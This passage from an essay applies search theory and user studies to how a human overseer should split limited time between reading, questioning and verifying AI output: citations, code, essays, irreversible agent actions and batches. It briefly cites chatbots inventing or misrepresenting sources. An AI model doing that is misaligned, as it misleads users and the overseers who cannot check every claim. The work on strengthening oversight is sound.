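*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which chatbots misrepresented their sources or invented them. An invented source may be easy to spot, but only if someone tries to open it. In a user study for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references and a smaller share of the other systems' references. An overseer who spends ten minutes asking for ten sources and opening one of them may feel reassured, but has not checked the other nine.

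### Assumptions behind the figures

The calculations assume that verification exposes every false claim unless the supplied source hides the error. They also assume that flagged claims are equally likely to be checked whether they are true or false, and that the sources are equally likely to hide each error.

The most important assumption is that reading flags the two false claims independently. If both came from the same misread table, a reader might flag both or neither. If those outcomes are equally likely, plan C finds at least one false claim 50% of the time and plan B 49%, both slightly below plan A's 52%. Plans B and C still find more false claims on average, because they often find both. Correlated errors therefore weaken the case for reading if one false claim is enough to send the report back, but not if the overseer wants to repair as many claims as possible.

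The five minutes per claim is roughly in line with *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), in which 22 people used digital tools to check claims in data-driven articles. They gave six verdicts each in sessions that averaged 24 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict. They also judged 11% of the claims unverifiable, which none of the four plans allows for.

### What to check first

The order of checks matters if the overseer can stop early. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a version of this problem in which someone can pay to open closed boxes, one at a time, and keep the best prize they find. An overseer faces this problem when an assistant has written several programs for the same job and the overseer needs only one that works well.

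In Weitzman's example, a company can investigate two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to investigate and will save either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is cheaper to investigate, safer and better on average, yet the company should investigate omega first, because it can skip alpha if omega succeeds and still turn to alpha if omega fails. Leaving out the time each project takes, starting with omega is worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with alpha.

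Weitzman's rule gives each box a reservation price, the guaranteed prize that would make opening the box just barely worthwhile. For a box with cost *c* and uncertain prize *x*, it is the value *z* at which

*c* = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)].

Alpha's reservation price is 70 and omega's is 140. The best policy is to open boxes from the highest reservation price down, and stop once the best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

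When every successful box holds the same prize, the rule is to open the box with the highest chance of success per unit of time. An overseer who needs only one false claim to send a report back can apply this rule directly.

The rule has important limits. If the company had time to investigate only one technology, it should choose alpha, which would be worth 62.5, over omega, which would be worth 28. A fixed hour creates the same problem whenever it runs out before the overseer would have chosen to stop. Weitzman also assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, but one misread table can make several claims false. Finally, the rule applies only when the best find is all that matters. As Olszewski and Weber point out in *A More General Pandora Rule?*, it doesn't handle payoffs that depend on everything found, as when the overseer repairs every error.

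An overseer can also accept work without checking it, whereas Weitzman's searcher must open a box before taking its prize. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, explain that allowing unopened boxes to be taken makes the best policy computationally hard to find. But a searcher who decides in advance which boxes they would take unopened can always do at least 80% as well as the best policy.

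They also describe a version in which each box takes several stages to inspect, such as a quick look followed by a full test. The searcher gives each box a new reservation price after every stage and continues with the box that has the highest price. An overseer could treat reading, questioning and verifying a program as three such stages, and drop a program as soon as another looks more promising. The proof requires the searcher to finish every stage before taking a prize, so it doesn't cover accepting a program after only reading it.

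*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives a rule for a search in which exactly one box holds the prize and each check shrinks the prize by a fixed proportion. Suppose a bug has one of five possible causes and each check reduces the value of finding the right one by 10%. The overseer should check the most likely cause first, and act on a cause without checking it once they are more than 90% sure it is the right one.

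### Look for an error or for proof?

In *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, Che and Mierendorff (2018) ask which kind of evidence to look for. In their model, a person must choose between two irreversible actions and can search for conclusive evidence in favour of either. An overseer, for example, could search for an error in a program or for a proof that it is correct.

An overseer with time for only one search does better to look for evidence against what they already believe. Suppose they are 80% sure that a program is correct, and a search finds conclusive evidence 85% of the time if it exists. If they look for an error and accept the program when they find none, they are wrong 3% of the time (20% × 15%). If they look for a proof that the program is correct and reject it when they find none, they are wrong 12% of the time (80% × 15%).

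This can change when the overseer has more time. Suppose the overseer is only 60% sure and can search twice, and that a wrong verdict is 16 times as bad as making one search.

| What the overseer does | Average number of searches | Chance of a wrong verdict | Average total cost (wrong verdict = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for an error once | 1 | 6% | 12.3 |
| Looks for an error, and again if the first search fails | 1.66 | 0.9% | 11.3 |
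| Looks for a proof, and again if the first search fails | 1.49 | 1.35% | 10.7 |

Looking for a proof is best here because the program is probably correct, so that search is more likely to give an answer.

Che and Mierendorff find that when there is no deadline, the best approach depends on how sure the person is. Someone who is almost certain should act at once, and someone who is fairly sure should look for evidence against their belief and act if none turns up. Someone very unsure should look for evidence that confirms the likelier answer, if searching takes little enough effort. As mistakes become more serious, looking for confirmation is best over a wider range of beliefs. It is slower but never ends in a mistake, because the person acts only on conclusive evidence.

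That advice is easy to misapply because confirming evidence in this model is conclusive, whereas a few true statements in a doubtful answer don't prove the whole answer right. A machine-checked proof may establish that a program meets its specification, but no single finding can establish that all 40 claims in a report are true, so for most reports the overseer can only look for errors. A short deadline also favours looking for errors in work that the overseer already expects to be sound.

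### Code, essays, irreversible actions and batches

The right split depends on the work. The adjustments below are inferences from the theory and related experiments, and nobody seems to have tested them directly.

Overseers should spend more of the hour verifying when they can run the code. The first test might take ten minutes to set up and each later one only a minute, so an overseer could run about 50 in an hour. But most of the time should go into choosing tests and working out the right answers, since Dissanayake and colleagues found that people often ran tests that couldn't have exposed the defect. Tests also don't suit every task or user. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) suggests that an agent could instead supply whatever makes its work easiest to check, such as a short account of how a data program treats missing values. That account may be quicker to read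 than the code, but the overseer still has to test whether the program does what it describes.

When an essay makes few checkable claims, the overseer should spend more of the hour reading and questioning. If it makes only six factual claims, verifying all of them takes 30 minutes. The overseer could use the other 30 to look for gaps in the argument and ask the assistant which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

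Overseers who spend more time reading may still miss a lot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when reviewing long records of an agent's steps. Their standards for a correct result were also subjective and changed as they worked. Writing down the standard before reading might help, though this too is untested. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking AI answers about food science, recommends starting with an overview and looking at details only where something seems doubtful, but leaves open whether this reduces the total effort or just moves it elsewhere.

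Overseers should spend more time verifying an action that nobody can undo, and they have to do it before the agent acts. Suppose an agent proposes 30 actions, one of them irreversible, and finding an error in any one takes ten minutes on average. An overseer who gives each action two minutes has an 18% chance of finding an error in the irreversible one. Cutting the other 29 to one minute each leaves 31 minutes for it and raises the chance to 95%. For the other actions, the chance falls from 18% to about 10%, which is a good trade if their effects are easy to reverse.

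*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports this with a model of human attention in which the reviewer tires. In its opening example, one system sends its reviewer five actions a day and another sends 500. The second can be less safe because reviewing routine actions uses up the attention needed for a dangerous one. These results come from the model, not from experiments with people.

In a large batch, reading is the first activity to cut. Reading fifty reports at 20 minutes each would take almost 17 hours. A quick automated screen can do some of this work, and a paper by You shows that even a weak screen can make limited checks more productive. The overseer can then verify the most suspicious claims and a random sample of the rest, which also covers errors that training has made harder to see. When the batch contains several kinds of work, the method by Ye and colleagues can shift checks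 towards the kinds where the AI is least reliable, once there are enough results to judge.

Preparation also becomes more worthwhile, because the time it takes is spread over more checks. Suppose it takes 30 minutes to write instructions that make the assistant attach a source passage to every claim, and this saves two minutes per check. The overseer recovers the time after 15 checks, so the instructions wouldn't save time on one report with 12 checks, but they would save 90 minutes overall on a batch with 60.
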